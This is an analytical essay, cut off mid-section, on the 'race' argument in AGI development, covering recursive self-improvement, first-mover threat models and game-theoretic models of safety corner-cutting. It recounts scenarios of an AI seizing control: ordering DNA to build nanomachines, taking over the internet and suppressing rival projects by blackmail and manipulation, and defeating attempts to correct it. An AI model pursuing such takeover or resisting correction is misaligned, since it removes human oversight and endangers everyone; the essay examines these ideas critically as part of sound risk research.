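# The race argument in AGI development: must safe AI be built first, and can informal norms hold back self-improving AI?

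## What does it mean to call AGI development a race?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, want to build it, and executives, officials and journalists routinely describe their efforts as a race. Writers on AI risk were using the word in a narrower sense before most of these companies existed. They thought the first AI able to improve itself might determine humanity's future, so safe AI would have to arrive before unsafe AI. This race argument differs from the claim that one company or country should beat another, though people often use the urgency of one to support the other.

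### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable the AI must be. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) require it to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, a much higher standard than matching skilled people at most tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. How quickly AGI might lead to superintelligence matters a great deal to the race argument. The usual reason for expecting this to happen quickly is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that improves its successors, so that each generation speeds up the next.

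The British mathematician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the founding text of this debate, by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine, he wrote, would be the last invention humans ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the later dispute is about what to do when the reason to hurry conflicts with the need for control.

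Self-improvement in AI would not necessarily lead to an explosive growth in intelligence. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) described two opposing pressures. Each improvement makes the AI a better researcher, but researchers find the easy improvements first, and the remaining ones are harder to find. Writing for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they suspected that the first pressure would be stronger, because spare hardware might be available to run many fast copies of the AI and because humans are probably nowhere near the upper limit of possible intelligence. These reasons are not based on measurements, and they admitted that the rate of improvement is hard to estimate.

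If the first AI researcher needs a year to build its successor, and each successor needs half as long as the one before, then in theory an unlimited number of generations fits into two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an analysis from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the time per generation cannot keep shrinking, and that faster-than-exponential progress probably ends when it stops. If the minimum is an hour, people living through it wouldn't notice that there was a limit. If the minimum is six months, the halving stops after one step, so recursive self-improvement could be real and important without causing an intelligence explosion.

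Friendly AI is the institute's old name for AI whose benevolent motivations stay stable while it rewrites itself. Most people now say "safe" or "aligned" AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues used Gandhi as an example to explain the stability requirement. If Gandhi were offered a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it because he does not now want people to die. For the same reason, an AI with good goals should protect them when it upgrades itself, as long as it can predict what an upgrade will do. The difficulty they saw was giving the AI the right goals at the start, since human values are complicated and people cannot write them down just by looking inward.

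### Joy's proposal and the reply

The race framing took shape in an argument about whether to build such machines at all. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired (2000) about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought intelligent robots were possible by 2030. He feared self-replication and the prospect that knowledge alone might be enough for mass destruction, without rare materials or large facilities. He rejected defensive shields as too slow to build and about as dangerous as the threat. The only option he saw left was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

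Joy also feared an arms race, and thought that such a race is very hard to end once it has begun. But he thought people would be driven this time by habits, desires, the economic system and a competitive need to know, rather than by an enemy, as they were in the Manhattan Project in the 1940s.

He wanted compliance verified on an unprecedented scale, in cyberspace as well as at physical sites, rather than left to goodwill. He also wanted a code of conduct under which scientists would blow the whistle at personal cost. His models were the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally and the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. He thought verification was a difficult but solvable problem, and granted that commercial technologies would be harder to police than nuclear ones, where military and civilian work separate reasonably well.

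Joy repeatedly wrote that "we" must relinquish these technologies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) that no such "we" exists. He argued that a humanity able to decide together not to develop AI could more easily end world hunger. The most he could imagine was a ban by the United States and most other nations, which would give an advantage to noncompliant states and factions less likely to care about safety. As a test case, he wanted the whole world to give up nuclear weapons first, since they have few or no civilian uses.

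By 2010 the institute's answer was milder. Yudkowsky and colleagues cited Joy's call for global restriction and replied that well-designed AI could bring benefits as large as the dangers, such as eradicating diseases and averting nuclear war. They argued that these benefits, plus the competitive advantages of having AI, would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce, so they proposed promoting Friendly AI instead. They made the case against a treaty in one sentence, without examining an actual treaty or offering a model. Joy had already conceded something close to "difficult to enforce", so the two sides disagreed mainly about how to respond to that difficulty.

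### Three contests under one word

The same 2010 paper warns against an AI "arms race" because the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed might win. This warning seems less inconsistent with urging people to build Friendly AI first once we distinguish the contests that "race" can refer to, which differ in who is competing and what they could win.

One race is between AI safety research and AI capabilities research. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, wrote that capabilities research was ahead and widening its lead. In *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, Muehlhauser (2012) wrote that humanity loses if capabilities research wins. Safety research wins if methods for making superhuman AI safe exist before anybody can build it. No company or country wins this race, and a person can help safety research win without building any AI.

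His remedy was differential progress, which he called "differential intellectual progress" and defined as putting risk-reducing work ahead of risk-increasing work. Speeding up safety research and slowing capability research both count, because the definition concerns the gap between the two rates. Yudkowsky had already argued for the first approach in 2001 under the name "selective support". He advised people to pick a technology they like and accelerate it, which helps from the first supporter onward, whereas a ban requires a threshold of political power.

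Speeding up all progress would not necessarily help safe AI arrive first. An entry on *Differential intellectual progress* at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, argues that safe AI requires both AGI and a theory of how to make it safe, while unsafe AI requires only AGI. General progress brings both kinds closer, but it alone can be enough to produce the unsafe kind.

Capabilities work and safety work are harder to separate than the definition suggests. Among the arguments for racing, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include the claim that alignment research (research on getting AI to act as its designers intend) depends on progress at the frontier, because researchers need powerful systems to study and may later need them to help with the research. To the extent that this is right, slowing capabilities also slows safety, and the two are less like separate runners.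 Muehlhauser introduced his race with the words "To oversimplify", a caveat that deserves more attention than it usually gets.

A finished theory of Friendliness would help only if AI developers used it. Yudkowsky's 2001 list of what matters has separate entries for the intelligence needed to invent such a theory, to apply one, and to accept that Friendliness is necessary at all. The leading project might have excellent safety research available and never use it. So there is also a race between careful and careless builders, which is won if careful builders develop AGI first. The Singularity Institute joined this race by launching a Friendly AI project and trying to convert other projects to its approach.

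In a race to build AGI, moving faster can mean taking less care. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) gave the example of more computing power, which lets AI systems run faster or in more copies. This accelerates progress but also makes detailed human supervision infeasible. They concluded that the powers with the most optimistic estimates of the risk, or the most cavalier attitude to it, would be more likely to take the lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) later built a formal model of teams that skimp on precautions to finish first. A careful group that joins the race to beat less careful ones may have to abandon its own precautions to keep up.

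Most people now use "the AI race" to mean rivalry between companies, or between states such as the United States and China. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a stricter definition, in which an actor races to AGI if the goal of getting there faster than others primarily drives its decisions about AI development. A company that works quickly because customers pay for better models is not racing in this sense, and in 2025 they did not think a race to AGI was under way. Winning means revenue and market position for a company and, in the strong version, a decisive strategic advantage for a state. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

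Neither prize includes safety. A state could win the race against other states to build AGI and lose control of it the same week. Everyone, including that state's own citizens, would then have lost the race that Muehlhauser described.

### Arms race or finish line

In an arms race, rivals build up their stockpiles in response to each other, with no defined end. Coming late is a disadvantage but survivable. Shulman and Armstrong list the first tests of the first five nuclear powers as 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the latecomers still got their deterrent. In a race to a finish line, the runners-up eventually have nothing to gain by continuing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use "race" only for this second case, because a race needs a clearly defined goal state, and so they say there is no GDP race.

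Whether AGI development has a finish line depends on how much a lead would be worth. Shulman and Armstrong described how a small lead might become decisive. In their scenario, a state with a few months of sole access to advanced AI starts an intelligence explosion. Research accelerates so much that rivals only months behind have weapons many technological generations older, and the leader can safely disarm even a nuclear power. The mechanism fails without that acceleration. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. An essay from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) objects to the military metaphor more broadly. It groups AI with telecommunications and electricity, which are used throughout the economy,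 and electricity has no obvious winner.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states choosing between racing and a moratorium, and represents this disagreement as a number called the "winner's advantage". It runs from 0, where being first brings no extra benefit, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Near 1, second place is worth about as much as last, so a competitor has reason to accept large risks. Near 0, a country can let a rival go first and copy what works.

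The question about states is whether the owner of the first powerful AI gains a decisive lead, but for the claim that safe AI must come first, it is enough that the AI itself gains one, whoever built it. Talk of national races tends to hide this difference. Evidence that know-how leaks quickly between countries counts more directly against a national race than against the claim about safe AI, while evidence that self-improvement would be slow counts against both.

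### The claims behind the race argument

The race argument comes down to three claims, and each could be wrong without the others.

The first is that safe AI must come before unsafe AI because, as Muehlhauser put it, humanity may not get a second chance. The reason offered is Yudkowsky's first-mover argument, that the outcome depends mainly on the first mind to pass some threshold of intelligence. If early unsafe systems instead fail in ways that people can notice and repair, the order matters much less, and there is much less need to hurry.

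The next claim is that informal norms will not hold. A shared understanding not to build self-improving AI has no inspectors or fixed penalties, and a single group that ignores it may be enough to defeat it. Joy and his critics were not quite debating this claim, since Joy wanted inspections and the Singularity Institute doubted that even a treaty would work. If informal agreements fail, it doesn't follow that agreements with verification must fail too.

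The last claim is that the falling cost of computing makes both problems harder. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that more computing power lowers the skill needed to create AI but not the skill needed to invent a theory of Friendliness, because that depends on understanding. Cheaper computing would also bring AI within reach of noncompliant nations, then factions, and eventually a lone hacker. He guessed, without giving a derivation, that if computing power were very abundant, humanity might survive competition among ten first-rank projects but not a hundred. In 2010, however, he and his colleagues suspected that AI mainly required new insights in software rather than cheaper hardware, so it is unclear how much weight they put on falling costs.

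## Why would safe AI have to come first?

Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of the argument in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which he drafted in 2006. He started by asking how many people have to cooperate for a plan to work. He concluded that the most realistic way to survive advanced AI was to build the first powerful AI and make it safe, which a single group could do. That conclusion depends on how suddenly AI becomes powerful and how far the first project gets ahead of the others.

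### How many people have to cooperate

Yudkowsky classed plans for reducing risk as unanimous, majoritarian or local. A unanimous strategy fails if a single person or small group defects. He thought such plans were unworkable, although people keep proposing them. A majoritarian strategy needs the cooperation of most members of a large group, such as a country's voters, its parliament or the member states of the United Nations. Movements like this sometimes win, but winning takes decades of work and much luck, and it looks easier than it is because history books leave out the many movements that achieved nothing. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to do a particular job. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but he thought it vastly easier than changing world politics.

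In these terms, the "selective support" he had recommended in 2001 is a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous technology is majoritarian, and stopping it altogether tends to be unanimous. So he focused on the order in which technologies arrive. He wanted Friendly AI to arrive before molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. A safe superintelligence would help people cope with nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would supply the abundant computing power he had already warned about, an instance of what he jokingly called Moore's Law of Mad Science. If nanotechnology came first and humanity survived it, people would still have to solve the AI problem.

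Which class of strategy AI safety calls for depends on what AIs turn out to be able to do to us and to each other. Yudkowsky described four possibilities:

| What an unsafe AI can do | What safe AI can do | What survival requires |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself | A majority of safe AIs can protect people from an unsafe minority | Most developers build safe AI (majoritarian) |
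| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself | One safe AI, working with human institutions, can hold off any number of unsafe ones | One group builds safe AI (local and easy) |
| The first AI past a key threshold can wipe out humanity | A safe AI that passes the threshold first can prevent this | The first AI past the threshold is safe (local and hard) |
| One AI can wipe out humanity even if safe AIs resist | No AI can stop people from building more AIs | Nobody ever builds an unsafe AI (unanimous) |

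He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, so he planned for a world in which the first AI past the threshold has to be safe. This is what he meant by a first-mover effect. His favourite precedent was *Homo sapiens*. Chimpanzees are very close to us in evolutionary terms, but we got to language and technology slightly earlier and ended up with all the technology.

### The argument step by step

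With its steps separated, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Unless something prevents it, someone will eventually build AI that is smarter than humans.
2. An agreement not to build it won't prevent this, because one defector is enough to break it.
3. Beyond some threshold of intelligence, an unsafe AI could wipe out humanity.
4. A safe AI that crossed the threshold first could stop dangerous AIs from appearing or doing harm, or find some other way to protect humanity.
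5. The first AI to cross would have time to do this before another caught up.
6. Some group can make an AI safe on the first try, before anyone else builds one to a lower standard.

So the first AI across the threshold needs to be safe, and someone should try to make sure that it is. Yudkowsky stated the claims about what an unsafe AI could destroy and what a safe one could protect as the two assumptions that a first-mover effect needs. The other claims come from elsewhere in the chapter. Only the claim that some group can get it right first makes the conclusion useful as advice, and a reader could accept all the earlier claims but doubt that a careful group could win.

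Yudkowsky argued that hoping each new AI turns out fine is not enough, and compared building AIs to dealing cards from a deck. If one AI can destroy humanity and no AI can stop people from building more, a fatal one will eventually be built, just as the dealer will eventually turn over the ace of clubs. Suppose that each new AI has an independent 1% chance of being fatal. Humanity's chance of surviving is then about 50% after 69 AIs and about 10% after 230.

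The image assumes that the odds don't improve as more cards are dealt. If the danger started at 1% and halved with each new AI, the total risk would stay below 2% however many AIs people built. So the argument's strength depends on whether developers learn from earlier systems faster than new, more careless developers join in. Yudkowsky was pessimistic about this and wanted a card that would end the game. That card is the ace of hearts, a safe superintelligence, and he hoped it would be dealt before the ace of clubs.

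The same reasoning led him to dismiss AIs that their builders cap at a fixed level of ability. Such AIs may behave well, but if they can't defeat uncapped AIs or keep people from building them, the danger from uncapped AIs remains. This is a useful test for any claim that a company is making the world safer by building safe products, since a harmless model in one company's data centre doesn't stop a dangerous model in another's. But I think it is too strict to count only direct prevention. Capped AIs could, for example, help researchers find flaws in later systems, which would lower the risk from each new system even if people kept building them.

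### Could one AI really do that much damage?

To illustrate the claim, Yudkowsky imagined an attack that takes about a week. An AI works out how to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise them to order, and pays or tricks someone into mixing the vials that arrive. The proteins form a primitive nanomachine, which the AI uses to build better ones. He presented this as one path he could think of, and said something much smarter might find a better one.

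The individual steps are easy to attack. Laboratories can screen DNA orders, and nanomachines may need years of experiments that thinking cannot replace. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that finds one path blocked will look for another. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks DNA screening solves the whole problem, but it also makes the claim hard to test, because no list of blocked paths could count against it.

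He also held that whether a single defector can cause a catastrophe is a fact of nature that human decisions cannot change, like the speed of light. This seems only partly right. Although people can't decide how capable a particular design will be, their decisions about how well to protect its possible targets affect how much damage it can do.

### What the first safe AI would have to do

The first safe AI is meant to keep later unsafe ones from killing everyone, either by preventing their creation or by withstanding them. The same chapter gives reasons not to count on withstanding them. Yudkowsky pointed out that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and that no shield can stop a nuclear explosion. He was writing about nanotechnology, but if attack is generally easier than defence, a safe AI would do better to act before an unsafe one exists.

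The safe AI would have to know about every project in the world that might cross the threshold, tell the dangerous ones from the harmless ones, stop the dangerous ones, and keep doing so for as long as people are able to build AI. Yudkowsky gives examples of how a first mover could win. In one, AI-1 solves protein folding three days before AI-2, gets nanotechnology six hours before AI-2, and shuts down AI-2's research before it produces anything. In another, the first AI to take over the internet keeps other AIs from using it, then suppresses rival projects through economic dominance, covert operations, blackmail or social manipulation. He did not recommend these methods for a safe AI, but a safe AI would need to get the same result somehow.

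A safe AI that is built first may not be able to stop later unsafe ones without ruling over people. If its builders tell it not to interfere with other people, anyone can build a second AI that replaces it. If it does interfere, it has authority over what every laboratory on Earth may build, and it's hard to see who could overrule it. A question-and-answer page, *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?*, raises this problem for a proposal by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others that "good guys" use more powerful defensive AIs against misuse. The defensive AIs would need to be reliably good, which nobody yet knows how to ensure, and to keep a strong advantage over every unsafe AI. If they managed both, they might together become what the researcher Dan Hendrycks calls an "AI Leviathan", with power that nobody can contest.

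There are two separate reasons for alarm. The AI's goals could contain a mistake, which would be permanent if the AI can defeat every attempt to correct it. Or the AI could work exactly as its builders intended, but the rest of humanity had no say in what they intended. In the easy version of Yudkowsky's scenario, people can take back the power they give to safe AIs. He could not offer the same reassurance in the hard version, where the AI has to be strong enough to stop anyone.

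He responded to the danger by treating absolute power as an engineering assumption. By this standard, a design is wrong if the AI would hurt people once it could do anything it liked, however much power it actually has. The standard is sensible for designers, but it addresses only the danger of a mistaken design. It gives a rival government no particular reason to feel safe when it hears of a private project to build an unstoppable guardian.

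### Would one project pull away from the rest?

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this at length in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Hanson expected AI to improve through many innovations spread over many projects. He argued that a capable AI needs a large stock of knowledge and skills as well as a clever design, and that projects can buy, copy or trade much of what they need. A team that makes everything itself will therefore probably fall behind teams that share. Hanson also argued from history that latecomers shared more in the gains from farming and industry than in those from the rise of humans, because knowledge leaked more easily. He expected it to leak in the next acceleration too.

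Yudkowsky replied that AIs with different designs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. He also argued that the history of technology is a poor guide, because farmers and engineers improved their tools while the human brains that invented them stayed the same. An AI that improves its own intelligence might not follow the pattern that Hanson was extrapolating.

Hanson seems to have been right that several projects would advance side by side, since a number of companies now build comparable models with similar methods. The comparison with chimpanzees also looks weak here, because AI companies can read each other's papers and hire each other's researchers, while chimpanzees had no similar way to acquire language from humans. But none of this quite refutes Yudkowsky, whose claim was about what happens once AI does most of the research. We can only use evidence from before then to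 estimate how large a lead the first project is likely to start with.

His reasons for expecting a sharp jump were mostly analogies. He thought the distance between a fool and Einstein, which looks enormous to us, is tiny in the space of possible minds, so an AI might cross it quickly. He also noted that our ancestors' abilities increased sharply even though natural selection acted on them at a roughly steady rate. He compared self-improvement to a chain reaction, which behaves very differently just below and just above its critical point.

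Suppose each improvement in Yudkowsky's chain reaction leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements. One initial improvement then sets off about 1,667 in total (1 ÷ 0.0006), and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.0006, the process never dies out, and the number of improvements per round doubles about every 1,156 rounds. Yudkowsky is right that this is a difference in kind, but his argument also requires the process to be sudden, which depends on how long each round takes. If a round takes a second, the doubling takes 19 minutes. If a round takes a week, the doubling takes 22 years, and the other projects have plenty of time to catch up.

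In a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, AGI researcher Ben Goertzel disputed the view that any advanced AGI without a proof of friendliness would very probably destroy humanity. He accepted that AGI could be dangerous, but said that nobody had given a rigorous argument for such a high probability. He argued that engineers don't pick minds at random from all possible minds, and that they can shape and teach the ones they build. He also expected a good theory of AGI ethics to come from working with early, limited AGIs, which people could not do if they had to finish the theory first.

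This objection mainly challenges the requirement to get it right the first time. If early AGIs are too weak to cause a catastrophe but similar enough to later ones to teach us something, developers can practise on them. Yudkowsky worried that a sharp jump in capability would carry an AI through that range too quickly. So Goertzel's alternative also depends on the speed of improvement, although his complaint that the argument for near-certain doom is missing does not.

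Goertzel was open to the idea of a guardian AI. The 2013 version of Wikipedia's article *Friendly artificial intelligence* says he suggested an "AI Nanny" with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers. It would protect people from other existential risks and delay unfriendly AI until researchers had solved the safety problems. This is more modest than a permanent superintelligent ruler and would leave more of the thinking to humans. But the AI Nanny would still need enough power to hold back everyone else, and someone would have to decide when to end the delay.

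### If AI improves gradually

Yudkowsky argued that if he was wrong about sharp jumps, the aim would become making most AIs safe. Developers could learn from each other's successes, and most of them would not want to build something dangerous. Laws could require them to publish their safety strategies, or penalise those whose AIs cause damage. Such laws would not prevent every mistake, but that would be acceptable if a majority of safe AIs could contain the unsafe ones.

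He preferred to prepare for a sudden rise in intelligence because he thought wrongly expecting a slow one would do more harm than the opposite mistake. A bridge that can carry trucks can also carry cars, and an AI that stays safe through a rapid rise should stay safe through a slow one, but an AI that stays safe through a slow rise may not stay safe through a rapid one. This is a good argument about how to design the AI, but a much weaker one about how to run the project. Secrecy and haste might make sense if the first AI decides everything, but they could do real harm if progress is gradual and developers need to learn from each other.

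Gradual growth also doesn't guarantee that a majority of safe AIs would be enough to protect people. Humans built nuclear weapons by accumulating knowledge, without any sudden change in their intelligence. AI could advance in the same way, by small steps, until one system can find a weapon that no number of safe systems can counter. The argument that safe AI must come first assumes that defenders can't protect everyone from the worst AI of the day, and usually also that AI will improve quickly.

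### How strong is the self-improvement loop today?

The participants in 2008 had almost no measurements to argue about. There are some now, and people inside the industry take the question seriously enough that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic joined Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

The main reason to doubt that AI progress will become explosive is still that the easy improvements come first, leaving harder ones for later. The philosopher David Thorstad stressed this in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), along with the risk that a single bottleneck holds up the whole process. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence on returns to software research inconclusive, though those returns may be high enough for explosive growth.

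Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if the product of the strengths of these three links exceeds 1.

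They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and assume that research effort does too, so the link from effort to efficiency has a strength of 1. The link from efficiency to capability has a strength of about 6.5. The remaining link, from capability to research productivity, therefore needs a strength of 1 ÷ 6.5, which means that each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared.

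Multiplying by 9% gives a total of about 0.6, so the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration. It can still speed up progress a good deal. If each gain leads to another 0.6 times as large, the gains eventually add up to two and a half times the original one. Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop has been getting stronger, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

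The gap between today's 9% and the 15% threshold is not very reliable. The same source also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, which today's loop already exceeds. Other evidence points to a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort produces less progress than the 15% threshold is based on. The productivity figures are also uncertain because they are partly self-reported. Technical workers surveyed by METR, which evaluates AI models, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic gave a figure of roughly 4 times for one of its models.

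Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used a different model, in which a self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of simulations. For this to happen, AI has to become able to do more of the research tasks and cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do, and rapid progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other. Recent trends suggest that the range of tasks is growing fast enough, but that efficiency is improving at roughly the minimum rate needed. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The 49% reflects uncertainty about the model's inputs but not the possibility that the model itself is wrong, so it should not be read as the probability of an intelligence explosion in the real world.

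An acceleration could also be too narrow to produce the kind of AI that Yudkowsky described. Computers are good at problems where they can easily check the answer, such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could keep getting better at optimising algorithms without improving as quickly at other valuable work. Gains in optimisation could also hit a ceiling. Software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient, however intelligent the AI improving it. An AI that excels at training AIs but is mediocre at politics, engineering and deception would not obviously be able to shut down its rivals.

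### When a lead of a few months matters

If the leader is three months ahead and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the runner-up needs about 1.3 times as much computing power to match the leader, which a rich company or government could probably find. As long as efficiency keeps growing at that rate, the ratio stays the same, so the leader's advantage doesn't grow.

In Shulman and Armstrong's scenario, a lead of a few months becomes decisive because progress speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI labour could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years, because total AI thinking is growing more than 500 times faster than total human thinking. If algorithms also improved at ten times today's pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the current rate, and the runner-up would need about 16 times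 the leader's computing power to match it.

A leading developer can pull further ahead of a rival without anything like infinite growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that capability can grow faster than exponentially even if the time per generation never shrinks. In one of his examples, each generation adds the square of its own ability, so an ability of 2 grows to 6, then 42, then 1,806. A rival that is always one generation behind trails by a factor of 3, then 7, then 43, whereas with ordinary doubling it would always trail by a factor of 2.

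Ord concludes that self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, which he considers one reason to restrict it. Larger jumps between models would also give society fewer chances to learn from moderately powerful ones, and Goertzel's approach depends on that learning. A single unsafe AI that designs its successors could corrupt all of them, so the AI might end up with the advantage instead of whoever was leading the race.

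A leader can also lengthen its lead in more ordinary ways. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data that help make the next models better. Competitors can shorten the lead by hiring the leader's staff or stealing its models, and theft can wipe out a large lead as easily as a small one. A company may also have a lead that its released products don't show, because it is using its best model privately.

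None of these calculations shows how much better an AI has to be to stop everyone else. In Yudkowsky's example, six hours are enough because by then AI-1 has nanotechnology and AI-2 does not. Without such technology, the leader needs factories, armies and governments to turn better research into control over other people's laboratories. That takes time, and the other laboratories' owners would notice.

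## Does racing make the winner's AI less safe?

Racing to build safe AI first only helps if the winner was careful along the way. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues worked out how far teams would cut their precautions to finish first. That depends on how many teams there are, how hostile they are, how much cutting corners helps, and what they know about each other.

### How much safety a team gives up

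Each of n teams has a capability c between 0 and µ, with all values equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety, and otherwise works safely.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much a team can gain by skimping on safety. If µ is 0.1, all the teams are about equally capable, and a slightly more reckless one beats the rest. If µ is 10, the most capable team usually wins even if it takes every precaution.

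Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice, they all pick the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se to it, because the rival's AI would have been safe with probability s, and the team would then have lost e by coming second. So the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. That comes to ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

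se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1. If both start at full safety, a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 gains about 0.01 in expected payoff and loses only 0.005, so it has reason to do so. Both teams benefit from further cuts until their safety level s reaches 0.5, where the gain from another such cut has fallen to 0.005 and equals the loss. The risk of disaster is then 50%. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the risk is 80%.

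Extra teams make things worse because they leave each team with less reason to worry about causing a disaster. A team with ten rivals probably won't win, so its recklessness probably won't be what causes the disaster, and it gives that possibility less weight. Yet a given cut in safety raises its chance of winning by the same ε/µ as if it had only one rival.

Halving enmity to 0.5 reduces the risk from 50% to zero for two teams, and from 80% to 60% for five. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues also give the risk when teams know more:

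| Teams | µ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

### Why knowing more can hurt

The most surprising result is that the risk is always lowest when the teams know nothing. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, teams that know nothing take full precautions and the risk is zero.

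If each team learns its own capability, a weak team knows it will win only if its rival is weak too. Since it probably won't win, it has little to lose by cutting corners. In this example a team with capability x chooses a safety of x/2, so a team at 2 takes full precautions and a team at 1 takes half. The more capable team still wins. Its capability is 4/3 on average, so its average safety is 2/3 and the risk is 33%.

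If all capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety level, s, depends on its margin over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. That is worthwhile only if its own chance of a safe AI, s − Δ, is better than its expected payoff if the leader wins, s(1 − e). The leader can therefore prevent this by choosing s = Δ/e, or full safety if the margin is at least e. At e = 1, a leader with a margin of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Even a very capable team takes almost no precautions if its rival is equally capable. The average risk over all possible margins is 42%.

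The more capability matters, the more the risk depends on whether teams know each other's capabilities. If teams know only their own, risk is high only when all of them are weak, but if capabilities are public, the top two only need to be close, which happens more often. So at µ = 4 the risk is 8% when teams know only their own capabilities and 23% when capabilities are public. When enmity and µ are both low, public knowledge can be the safer case, as the third row of the table shows.

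Adding teams can also lower the risk in one case. With e = 0.5, µ = 6 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because the winner among five teams is less likely to have low capability. Armstrong and colleagues still recommended merging teams, since splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

In 2013 they thought the real world was close to the case of complete ignorance. Organisations knew what resources they had, but nobody knew how hard AI was to build. That seems less true now that developers publish test results for each new model and can try each other's products.

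This does not show that inspections or openness would make AI development more dangerous, because the teams choose their safety once, at the same time, so none can respond to a rival slowing down by doing the same. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that each decide when to stop for good. Seeing each other's decisions helps the firms stop, because each knows its rival will notice if it does. If the news arrives late, each firm prefers to stop second and waits for confirmation that the other has stopped.

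### If unsafe work is faster and cheaper

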